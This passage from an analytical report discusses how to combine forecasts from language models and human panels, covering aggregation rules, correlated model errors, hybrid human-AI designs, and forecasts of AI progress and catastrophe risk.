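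For language models, it matters how close the seed questions are to the target questions, because the models' skill varies so much by topic. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, the models came closer to the truth than a flat guess of 50% on 88.9% of questions about personality traits, but on only 60.9% of questions from a US health survey. On the health questions, their median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. A weight based on a model's answers about personality would have been a poor guide to its accuracy on health.

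### From months to decades

Even a good set of seeds only tests forecasts over a few months, and a forecaster that is well calibrated over that period may be overconfident over longer ones. This happened with TinyCast, a small forecasting program that extends data series and is not a language model. Its 80% ranges contained the truth 83% of the time at short range, 67% at medium range and 60% at long range (*TinyCast*, 2026). An analyst with only short-range seeds would have judged it well calibrated. The cause is specific to this program, which builds each stretch of a long forecast on its median for the previous stretch and so doesn't account for the growing uncertainty. But any forecaster can make a similar mistake by treating next year's best guess as a fact when forecasting the year after.

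Some habits probably carry over from seed questions to long-range forecasts. A model that gives very narrow ranges for next month's figures is unlikely to give suitably wide ones for 2045, so seed questions can expose gross overconfidence. The ranking of good models is much less likely to carry over. Success over six months depends largely on knowing the current figures and how fast they usually change. A forecast of when AI will do most AI research depends on other things, such as whether automated research speeds itself up or runs into a shortage of computing power. Two models can make the same forecasts for next year and still differ by decades on when AI will do most AI research.

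An analyst could partly test whether a ranking of models holds over time by using seed questions that resolve after one, three, six and twelve months. If the best model at one month is no longer the best at twelve, there is no reason to trust the ranking for 2045. A stable ranking would be mildly encouraging. Longer tests are difficult because models go out of date quickly. A model trained in 2023 could now have a three-year record, but hardly anyone would still put it on a panel. For questions about distant outcomes, analysts can therefore reasonably use seeds to widen the models' ranges and to drop a clearly unreliable model, but not to give one strong model more weight than another.

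## How should several models' forecasts be combined?

Seed questions rarely justify giving one strong model more weight than another, so an analyst usually has to choose a rule for combining several forecasts that count about equally. If five models put the probability of an event at 55, 60, 70, 80 and 95%, the combined forecast could be anywhere from 70 to 88%, depending on the rule.

### The main rules

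The mean of the five forecasts is 72% and the median is 70%. Another rule averages the odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A forecast of 80% is odds of 4 (0.8/0.2), and 95% is odds of 19. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

(1.22 × 1.5 × 2.33 × 4 × 19)^(1/5) ≈ 3.18

Odds of 3.18 correspond to a probability of 3.18/4.18, or 76%. This is higher than the mean because the step from 80 to 95% is much larger in odds than in percentage points. Averaging the log-odds (the natural logarithms of the odds) gives the same answer.

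Extremizing pushes the average away from 50% by multiplying the average log-odds by a number d greater than 1. *AIA Forecaster* sets d to √3, or about 1.73. Multiplying the five forecasts' average log-odds of 1.16 by this number gives 2.00, or 88%.

Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, corrects a forecast using the panel's record on resolved questions:

log-odds of corrected forecast = a × log-odds of original forecast + b

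A value of a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, a value below 1 pulls them towards it, and b moves them all up or down. Suppose a panel's past forecasts were too close to 50% and also too high overall, and the best fit is a = 1.3 and b = −0.4. The mean of 72% then becomes 70%. When b is 0, the calculation is the same as extremizing.

The median is the safest choice when a panelist may have misread the question or misplaced a decimal point. *AIA Forecaster* reports that on ForecastBench, the median of a survey of the general public had a Brier score of 0.1450, compared with 0.1586 for the mean. For superforecasters, who make fewer large errors, the median scored 0.1110 and the mean 0.1123, and for ten runs of the AIA system there was practically no difference. For numerical questions, Metaculus averages its teams' whole distributions instead of taking a median, so that disagreement produces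 a wider range.

Extremizing makes sense when the panelists have different evidence. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two forecasters each find a separate clue that brings them to 70%, or odds of 2.33. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, and forecast 84%. Averaging gives 70%, as though the second clue added nothing. But if both forecasters had found the same clue, 70% would be right. Language models that work from one briefing are closer to sharing the same clue, so the argument supports only mild extremizing for them.

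Individual models' forecasts may also be too cautious, which is a separate reason to extremize. The AIA system's forecasts tended to be too close to 50%, and recalibrating them with a = √3 lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. When Metaculus recalibrated its tournament bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier scores improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

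Other panels are overconfident. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) combined the forecasts of 15 models on 94 questions that resolved after the models' training ended. The mean scored 0.313 and the median 0.343 (lower is better), and the geometric mean of odds did worse than either. All three did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. The mean therefore did best because it was the least confident of the three, and extremizing would probably have made the scores worse.

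Before correcting a panel's forecasts, an analyst should therefore check which way they err, preferably on questions like the target. When the AIA researchers fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the score improved only to 0.1104, worse than the score from using √3.

### Rare catastrophes

The rules' results differ much more when the event is unlikely and one panelist's estimate is far higher than the rest. The right-hand column of this table shows a panel whose estimates of the probability of a catastrophe are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 25%.

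| Rule | Forecasts of 55, 60, 70, 80, 95% | Forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72% | 5.4% |
| Median | 70% | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 76% | 0.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with d = √3 | 88% | 0.02% |
| Mean, recalibrated with a = 1.3 and b = −0.4 | 70% | 1.6% |

The mean is more than ten times the median, and it depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. If that estimate had been 2.5% instead of 25%, the mean would have been 0.9%. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive than the mean to the lowest estimate. If the lowest estimate had been one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the geometric mean would have fallen from 0.8% to 0.2%, while the mean would hardly have changed.

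The best way to combine the five estimates depends on why one of them is 25%. If they reflect five different views of how the world works, and the analyst thinks each view has a one-in-five chance of being right, then the probability of the catastrophe is the mean, 5.4%. A planner who used the median would ignore a one-in-five chance that the risk is 25%. If the high estimate comes from a misread question, the median is better than the mean, and asking a clearer question is better than either. The outlier's reasons are worth reading before choosing a rule, and all five estimates are worth publishing along with the combined one.

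Extremizing is a bad idea for such questions. Here it gives 0.02%, lower than any of the five estimates. It pushes forecasts away from 50%, when it should push them away from the probability they started at. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance before anyone looks into it, and two forecasters find separate clues that each raise it to 5%. Someone with both clues would answer about 22%, but extremizing with d = 2, the value that was exactly right for the two forecasters at 70%, gives 0.3%.

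Forecasting tournaments can't show which combination rule is best for catastrophes. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 5.4% gets a Brier score of 0.003 and a forecast of 0.5% gets a score of almost 0. The scores barely differ, even though the two forecasts would justify very different precautions.

### Correlated errors

None of these rules can cancel an error that all the panelists share. Suppose each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

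[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the correlation between models' errors is r = 0.6, averaging five forecasts leaves 68% of the error variance of a single forecast, and averaging a hundred leaves 60%. The five reduce variance as much as about 1.5 independent forecasts would (1/0.68), and adding more models cannot raise that figure above about 1.7.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. According to the formula, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

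That probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so a surprising outcome counts as an error for all the models. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and two forecasters independently miss it by about 20 points each. The outcome adds a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to both errors, and each forecaster's own mistake adds 0.2² = 0.04. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.21/0.25, or 0.84, even though their mistakes are independent. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human studies measured errors the same way on similar questions.

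The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Their mean is therefore about 11 points too high, and adding more models with the same bias would not reduce that error. Recalibration could reduce it through b. *OptimismBench* (2026) also found that most models shared a bias, with 14 of 16 too optimistic and the other two, both from Anthropic, too pessimistic. The bias disappeared when the text stated the probability outright.

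Exam questions have fixed answers, so chance outcomes can't inflate the correlation between models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture in a larger set of 349. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, which weakens the case for panels of leading models.

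Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, traced part of the correlation to the stage of training in which a model learns to favour the kinds of answers that people or other models have preferred. After this stage, the correlation between the errors of repeated runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion.

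Among small models that had finished training, the correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.44. That is a bigger effect than the forecasting studies of personas would suggest, though accuracy did not clearly change. The questions came from a quiz about popular misconceptions, where models trained on the same myths are especially likely to make the same mistakes. The correlations may therefore differ in size for forecasts, but mixing models probably still has an advantage.

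### Which models, and how many

For squared errors, the benefit of averaging follows from an exact identity:

Brier score of the mean = average Brier score of the panelists − average squared distance of their forecasts from the mean

If five panelists forecast 55, 60, 70, 80 and 95% and the event happens, their average Brier score is 0.099, while their mean forecast of 72% scores 0.078. The difference of 0.021 is the average squared distance of the five forecasts from their mean. That distance doesn't depend on the outcome, so an analyst can calculate in advance how much the mean will improve on the panelists' average score.

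But the identity doesn't mean that more disagreement always makes a panel better. Douven points out that the terms can't vary independently. Replacing a good panelist with an eccentric one increases the spread but usually raises the average error too.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 Metaculus questions to score all 101 possible mixtures of five forecasts drawn from five models, with at most three forecasts from any one model. The best mixture used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

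Aitchison and colleagues then removed each model in turn and found the best mixture of the rest. On a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, removing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the two made nearly the same forecasts. The mixtures were chosen and scored on the same questions, without confidence intervals, so the exact proportions are unreliable. A more plausible conclusion is that a second leading model adds little if its forecasts closely follow the first's.

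Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament is better evidence on team size, because Metaculus ranked the bots on one set of questions and tested the teams on another. The top bot alone scored −4.51, on the scale where 0 means equal to the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2, and the differences between them were too small to separate from noise. Scores fell as Metaculus added weaker bots beyond the first ten, then levelled off at about fifty bots.

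Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, also found that a few models are enough. They sorted 70 ForecastBench entrants into 16 overlapping groups, so that the entrants in each group had answered the same questions, and tried to match the best model in each group by combining weaker ones. With fitted weights, some pair of weaker models succeeded in 11 groups, some set of three in 12, and sets of four or five in 11.

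Those counts make combining forecasts look more reliable than it is, because a group was counted if even one of its many combinations succeeded on the test questions. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched the best model when combined with fitted weights and 6% when combined with a simple mean. The fitted weights did not have to add up to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. Still, for 66% of the pairs, the simple mean was at least as accurate as each of the two models alone.

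Adding models can also make a panel worse than its best member. In the forecasting tournament on new ventures in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), panels of the top three models and of all 20 both did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. But in both cases the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results. Someone who has to choose in advance might pick the wrong one, and a small panel of strong models protects against that.

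### A supervisor for the panel

The AIA system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, uses ten agents that each choose their next search based on what they have found so far. A supervisor model runs searches to settle the agents' disagreements, then gives a revised forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. If its confidence is high, the system replaces the mean of the ten agents' forecasts with the revised forecast. Otherwise it keeps the mean. Finally, it recalibrates the result with a = √3.

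*AIA Forecaster* compares several ways of combining the ten forecasts before recalibration, on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor combines the ten without searching | 0.1168 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches, and changes the mean only when confident | 0.1125 |

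A supervisor that only read the forecasts did worse than simple averaging, apparently because it gave too much weight to outliers. Li and colleagues also got a poor result from a similar design when the supervisor could not run new searches. With searches, the supervisor improved on the mean by 0.0015, less than a quarter of the gain from recalibration. That difference is small for a backtest of about 500 questions, in which an estimated 1.65% of search results leaked later information. An analyst with limited time should probably start with the mean and a recalibration.

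Averaging helped even when all ten runs came from one system. In a separate test on questions from a prediction market, the Brier score fell sharply as the number of runs rose from one to five, but only a little more as it rose from five to fifteen.

Recalibration also complicates comparisons with people, because it can improve their forecasts too. The best value of a for the superforecasters was 1.72, almost the same as the value the AIA system used. The system was still slightly ahead after both sets of forecasts were recalibrated, but comparing its recalibrated forecasts with the superforecasters' original ones would have exaggerated its lead.

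### Crowds of models and crowds of people

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues compared the median forecast of 12 language models with the forecasts of 925 people on 31 questions from a live tournament. They found no significant difference and reported that a crowd of models could rival a human one. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a substantial difference, and the people were mostly ordinary volunteers.

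Models have since passed that kind of crowd. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 update from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that the public's median forecast had dropped on ForecastBench from second place to 22nd within a year. Superforecasters still led, scoring 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model at the time (lower is better).

A prediction market is harder to beat because its traders update the price as news arrives. Douven compared the mean forecast of 15 models with prices on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, on 208 questions that resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. The models' mean scored 0.266 and the final market price 0.098. But the models could not search the web and had no information about events after their training ended, while the final price could reflect news until the market closed.

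Douven tried to correct for this by using the market price from August 2025, when the newest model's training ended. The market then scored 0.132, still half the models' score. But about three quarters of the questions had already resolved by that date, so for most of them the "matched" price was still the closing price. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is fairer because its training ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the questions had resolved. It scored 0.347, and the market at that date scored 0.204. The market was clearly better even without later news, but by much less than in the headline figures.

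Some of the models may have learned outcomes in training, which would have given them an advantage. On all 208 questions, the five small models' mean forecast had a 36% higher (worse) Brier score than the ten commercial models' mean forecast. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended, it was only 9% higher.

On those 94 questions, Douven also tested a logistic regression that learned from earlier questions how to combine the 15 forecasts. It scored 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the mean. Douven attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors, and the regression did give more weight to models with unusual errors than to accurate models. But forecasting 50% on every question would have achieved nearly nine tenths of the improvement. A simpler formula, based only on the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's, scored 0.243, and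 its forecasts always fall between 27% and 73%. Much of what the regression learned may have been that models without access to the news should be less confident.

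## Do panels of humans and models do better than either alone?

Combining several language models does not remove the errors they share. People know things that nobody has written down, and they may make different mistakes. A hybrid panel of humans and models could therefore forecast more accurately than either group alone, even if one group is less accurate than the other.

There are four main ways to build one. In each, an unwanted number can influence someone's estimate at a different point.

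| Design | Where anchoring can enter | Order of steps that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A model advises a human forecaster | The person sees the model's number before forming a view | The person records an estimate, consults the model, then records a second estimate |
| A model sits on the panel as one voice | The summary after the first round, for people and models alike | Every panelist answers privately before anyone sees a summary |
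| A model moderates, summarises or attacks the arguments | The briefing, or the moderator's choice of arguments to stress | Private estimates come first, and the moderator then passes on reasons without recommending a number |
| People and models forecast apart, and the analyst averages | Numbers that appear in both sides' briefings | Neither side sees the other's forecast, and the analyst fixes the weights in advance |

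### A model as adviser

In the best-known trial, *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 to answer six questions about what would happen by the end of December, including how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea that month. Some participants could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, while others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a much weaker model that gave no forecasts.

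The table gives the errors in units of the control group's standard deviation. One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, had an outsized effect, so the table also gives the results without it.

| Assistant | Average person's error | Without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
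| GPT-4-Turbo, good advice | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, biased advice | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The good assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, although the difference was not significant. The biased assistant probably came out ahead because of the Bitcoin question. Many participants gave answers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and the biased assistant happened to push people towards much higher numbers. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, but its result is more plausible than the original ranking.

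It is still surprising that the biased assistant helped, because its forecasts were between 13% and 471% too high when the researchers asked for them directly. But participants could type in any number, and most people have little idea how many aircraft are in the air on a given day. Advice that is several times too high can still keep them from giving an answer that is a hundred times too high. The same advice would probably help less on a question that asks for a probability, because answers must fall between 0% and 100%, which limits how far off people can be.

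Schoenegger and colleagues also worried that people using the same assistant would make the same mistakes, which would make their median less accurate. They found no consistent loss of accuracy, but on the five remaining questions (last column of the table), the biased assistant made the average person more accurate and the group's median nearly twice as inaccurate. This would happen if the assistant prevented wild guesses but pulled everyone in the same wrong direction. That explanation is an inference, because the study tested the accuracy of the median, not how similar the forecasts were.

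The trial had no group without an assistant, so the gains of 24 and 28% are relative to people with a weak chatbot. GPT-4-Turbo is also long out of date.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a newer but much smaller pilot that did have a human-only group. Participants worked in teams of three but entered individual forecasts on live Polymarket questions, which resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams could use one of four models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then grouped the participants who had a model by how they had used it.

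| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned with the model did very well but did not beat the market, although Ming's text suggests they might have. Ming identified this group after the fact, and nobody knows whether their way of working made them accurate or whether they would have been accurate anyway. It is safer to compare everyone who had a model with everyone who did not. The 42 people with a model averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than the people without one and much worse than the models alone. Even those who mostly adopted the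 model's answer would have done better by submitting the unchanged forecasts of the weakest of the four models, which scored 0.071.

The nine people who used the model to check a guess followed the usual advice on anchoring, which is to form a view first, as the table of designs recommends. They scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Nine people are too few to overturn the advice, but they illustrate how someone who has committed to an answer can anchor on it and use the model only to confirm it. The analyst can avoid this by keeping the person's first estimate and averaging it with the model's, instead of letting the person decide how far to move.

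### A model as panelist or moderator

Hybrid Delphi studies have mostly measured whether models agree with experts. In *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* (2024), Mueller, Thoring and colleagues revisited a 2021 Delphi study in which 20 experts had rated 23 scenarios about the office of the future, such as self-driving cars that double as meeting rooms. They had GPT-4 rate the same scenarios under 20 personas with matching expertise. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.64 and fell on the same side of neutral for 18 of the 23 scenarios.

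The model's ratings were more extreme than the experts' and varied much less. On a scale from −2 to +2, the standard deviation within a scenario averaged 0.47 for the personas and 1.13 for the experts. The personas called a scenario very unlikely only once in 420 ratings, while the experts did so 41 times. Mueller and colleagues tried to imitate individual experts by giving the model the experts' names and careers, but the resulting ratings had a correlation of only 0.11 with the experts' own.

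These results suggest a problem with adding many copies of a model to a panel of human experts. Suppose eight people estimate a risk at about 10%, and twelve personas on one model estimate it at about 30%. The median of the twenty estimates is about 30%, although the twelve personas are close to a single opinion. It would be better to combine the personas' estimates first and give the result a weight the analyst has chosen in advance.

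Mueller and colleagues never showed the people and the model each other's ratings, so they did not run a full hybrid panel. They recommend having both sides rate independently and labeling AI feedback in later rounds. Labeling is honest, but it weakens Delphi's protection against deference, because some people will trust a comment more if they know it came from an AI and others will dismiss it. A reasonable compromise is to tell panelists at the start that some members are models and to reveal which ones after the final estimates.

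Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, ran panels that included a model. They first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the questions behind six published expert statements on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and back pain, and allowed it only sources available at the time. It reached the published conclusion on 95% of the items, though it may have learned some of these conclusions in training. They also put 20 questions about insomnia to six new clinicians, and the model again agreed with the direction of the experts' answers 95% of the time.

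Speed and Metwally then ran two panels on sports training, each with six senior experts and Gemini as a separate respondent. The panels reached some form of consensus on more than 90% of the questions, and on strength training Gemini differed from the experts on four of 159 items. They conclude that a model can summarise the literature while a small panel supplies practical experience. That may be right for training advice, but the panels were not asked to predict events, so none of these percentages measures forecasting accuracy.

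Statisticians have also begun to try models in SHELF exercises, where experts could debate a model's judgment. In a small trial in the summer of 2025, ten models read an evidence dossier and estimated, among other things, the length of the largest living giant squid. All ten gave coherent first judgments, and their final medians ranged from about 12 to 18 metres. When told to check their answers, about half sometimes changed their numbers in ways that contradicted their own reasoning. No human experts took part, so the trial shows only that models can follow the procedure. Experts who did take part would need to record their own judgments before seeing the model's.

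There is even less evidence on models as moderators or critics. In one set of sessions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people entered a chat room and read arguments that two models had written earlier, without knowing whether the writers were people or models. This is a good way to test arguments on their merits, and forecasting researchers could copy it. Ming tried something related, using a small model that asked questions and refused to give answers. About 30% of the 30 people who used it reasoned with it in the productive way, compared with 21% of those with ordinary models. But people who would otherwise have copied an answer scored 0.149, no better than people working alone, and nearly everyone disliked it, rating their satisfaction at 1 to 2 out of 10.

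### Forecasting apart and averaging

The simplest design, a weighted average of human and model forecasts, has the best evidence. *AIA Forecaster* combines the AIA system's forecasts with market prices on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The researchers chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score, then tested the average on questions left out of the fit. They did the same for market questions from ForecastBench.

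| Questions | AIA system | Market price | Weighted average | Weight on the AIA system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |

On the busy markets, the system was clearly less accurate than the price, but averaging the two improved the forecast by about 5%. If the price was 60% and the system's forecast was 30%, the best weighted average was about 50%. The interval for the system's weight excludes zero, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

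Averaging did not help on ForecastBench, but this result is weaker evidence against averaging than it looks, because the system's forecasts in the table may already have used the market price. Their score of 0.075 matches the system's score with the price in its prompt, compared with 0.085 without it. If so, averaging the forecasts with the price counted the same information twice.

Another way to combine people and models is to give the model the human forecast as evidence. Those two scores show that the system with the price beat both the price alone and its own forecasts without it. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues had tried this earlier with GPT-4 and Claude 2 in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. Showing the models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17 to 28%, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.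 But averaging the human and model forecasts did even better. A current model may be better than those two at deciding how much weight to give a crowd's forecast.

The same summary describes work by Abels and Lenaerts (2025) on groups of 2 to 16 members, in which mixed groups beat both all-human and all-model groups. The models were individually more accurate, but the people's answers varied more.

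### When the less accurate side still helps

Suppose a model and a person each forecast two events, of which only the first happens. The model's forecasts are 90% and 40%, for an average Brier score of 0.085. The person's are 50% and 10%, which score 0.130. Averaging the two sets of forecasts gives 70% and 25%, which score 0.076, better than either alone. The person was less accurate overall but more accurate on the second event, where the model made its larger error.

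For forecasts without a consistent bias, there is a simple rule. If the analyst can choose the best weights, the less accurate side deserves some weight whenever

correlation of the errors < typical error of the better side / typical error of the worse side

Say the model is typically off by 10 points and the people by 15. Giving the people some weight then improves the forecast if the correlation between their errors and the model's is below 0.67. At a correlation of 0.3, the best weight for the people is 23%, which reduces the typical error from 10 points to 9.3. An equal average would be off by 10.2, slightly worse than the model alone. A weaker source can therefore improve a forecast, but can also make it worse if the analyst gives it too much weight. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors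 can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

The best weights are hard to find when nobody knows how accurate the model is, as with most questions about AI risk. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when someone in that position can be sure of gaining from a model. Their method estimates what the model would usually forecast, given the human forecast. It then adjusts the human forecast by a cautious fraction of the difference between the model's actual forecast and its usual one. For example, suppose a person forecasts 20%, and the model usually forecasts 25% in such cases but this time forecasts 45%. The difference is 20 points, so with a fraction of 0.2, the combined forecast is 24%.

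Byun and Wilder proved that some such fraction is guaranteed to help on average if the model is at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. If they are positively correlated, a gain is guaranteed only if the model is more informative or the person is less accurate.

They then measured the correlation between human and model errors in two sets of forecasts. On 43 survey experiments in social science, GPT-5-family models predicted the results much less accurately than people did, with a squared error of 0.0285 compared with 0.0104. The correlation was 0.22, and combining the human and model predictions reduced the error by about 3% relative to the best forecast from human predictions alone. When the prompt told the model to take a contrarian view, its own error rose to 0.0351, but the correlation fell to −0.34 and the reduction grew to about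 6%. Both gains are small, and this was the only one of 12 tests in which a prompt made the correlation negative.

On ForecastBench, the correlation was 0.96 and combining the forecasts barely improved accuracy. This result is somewhat suspect because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice that of answering 50% every time, which is hard to believe of a group that included skilled forecasters. The forecasts or outcomes may have been coded unusually. Errors measured against yes-or-no outcomes also look more correlated than the forecasters' actual mistakes, as they did in Spiro's comparison of models.

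### Will people keep adding accuracy?

*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) recommends "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". The main reason it gives is that machines learn from the past, so people keep an advantage where data is sparse and conditions are changing. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives interest-rate decisions as examples. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards no further rises in US rates, while the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Before the rate cut of September 2025, they kept the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system was briefly below 90%.

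These cases show that skilled people sometimes know something the market and the models have missed. But Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, chose the cases, and the second amounts to a difference of only about 0.01 in Brier score. Good Judgment also says it has not found language models equal to its superforecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. Its position is about combining people with AI, but its posts only compare the two and give no scores for the combination.

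Schoenegger and colleagues make the opposing argument by analogy with chess. People were much stronger than computers before 1994 and much weaker after 2004. In the decade between, a person working with a computer could improve its play. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that human input to forecasts may be useful for a similarly limited time.

Under the rule for weights, that could happen even if people got no worse. In the earlier example, people should get 23% of the weight when their typical error is 15 points and the model's is 10. If the model's error falls to 5 points and the correlation stays at 0.3, they should get about 1%, and including them makes no practical difference. An analyst who kept using an equal average would make the forecasts considerably worse.

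Models have improved quickly enough to make this a practical concern. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, but the Forecasting Research Institute was reporting likely parity by July. On Metaculus, the professionals' large lead over the best bots almost disappeared within a year. However, averaging human and model forecasts helps most when the two are equally accurate. Equal weights then reduce the error unless their mistakes are perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, the error variance falls by 10%.

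The current evidence therefore supports combining skilled people with good models, but not just any person with any model. Ming's untrained volunteers made the models' forecasts worse. Metaculus's professionals are much closer to the bots in accuracy, and averaging the two teams' forecasts on the 99 questions they shared in spring 2026 would be an easy and direct test of whether combining them helps. The benefit may also shrink because forecasters who consult the same models are likely to make the same mistakes.

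No published study appears to have scored a hybrid panel on AI timelines or AI risk. The closest result comes from one question in the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, about how many AI papers would appear on the preprint site arXiv in December 2023. The average error was 0.68 in the control group, 0.47 with the biased assistant and 0.30 with the good one. The result is very weak evidence about forecasts for 2045, because the question looked only five weeks ahead.

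Averaging human and model forecasts may also help less on questions about AI than on others. If Alexander is right that the best people and the best AI systems have both underestimated AI progress year after year, an average of their forecasts will also be too low. Short-range results can't justify unequal weights on such questions, so it makes sense to weight a strong human panel and a strong model panel equally, and to publish both forecasts beside the average.

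## What do human panels and language models say about AI timelines and catastrophe?

Publishing human and model forecasts side by side is most useful when both answer the same question, but on AI timelines and catastrophe they rarely do. Several large human panels have worked with detailed definitions and deadlines, while the best evidence about language models comes from one survey question with no deadline.

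### Forecasters rewarded for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute took them through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These rules should have given good arguments an unusually strong chance to spread, but the two groups stayed far apart on AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes a tournament figure of about 3% for human extinction from AI this century. That single figure doesn't show the roughly tenfold gap between superforecasters and experts, which Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

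By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
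| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four tests, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck than one, but they are not independent, because models that improve on one of these tests usually improve on the others.

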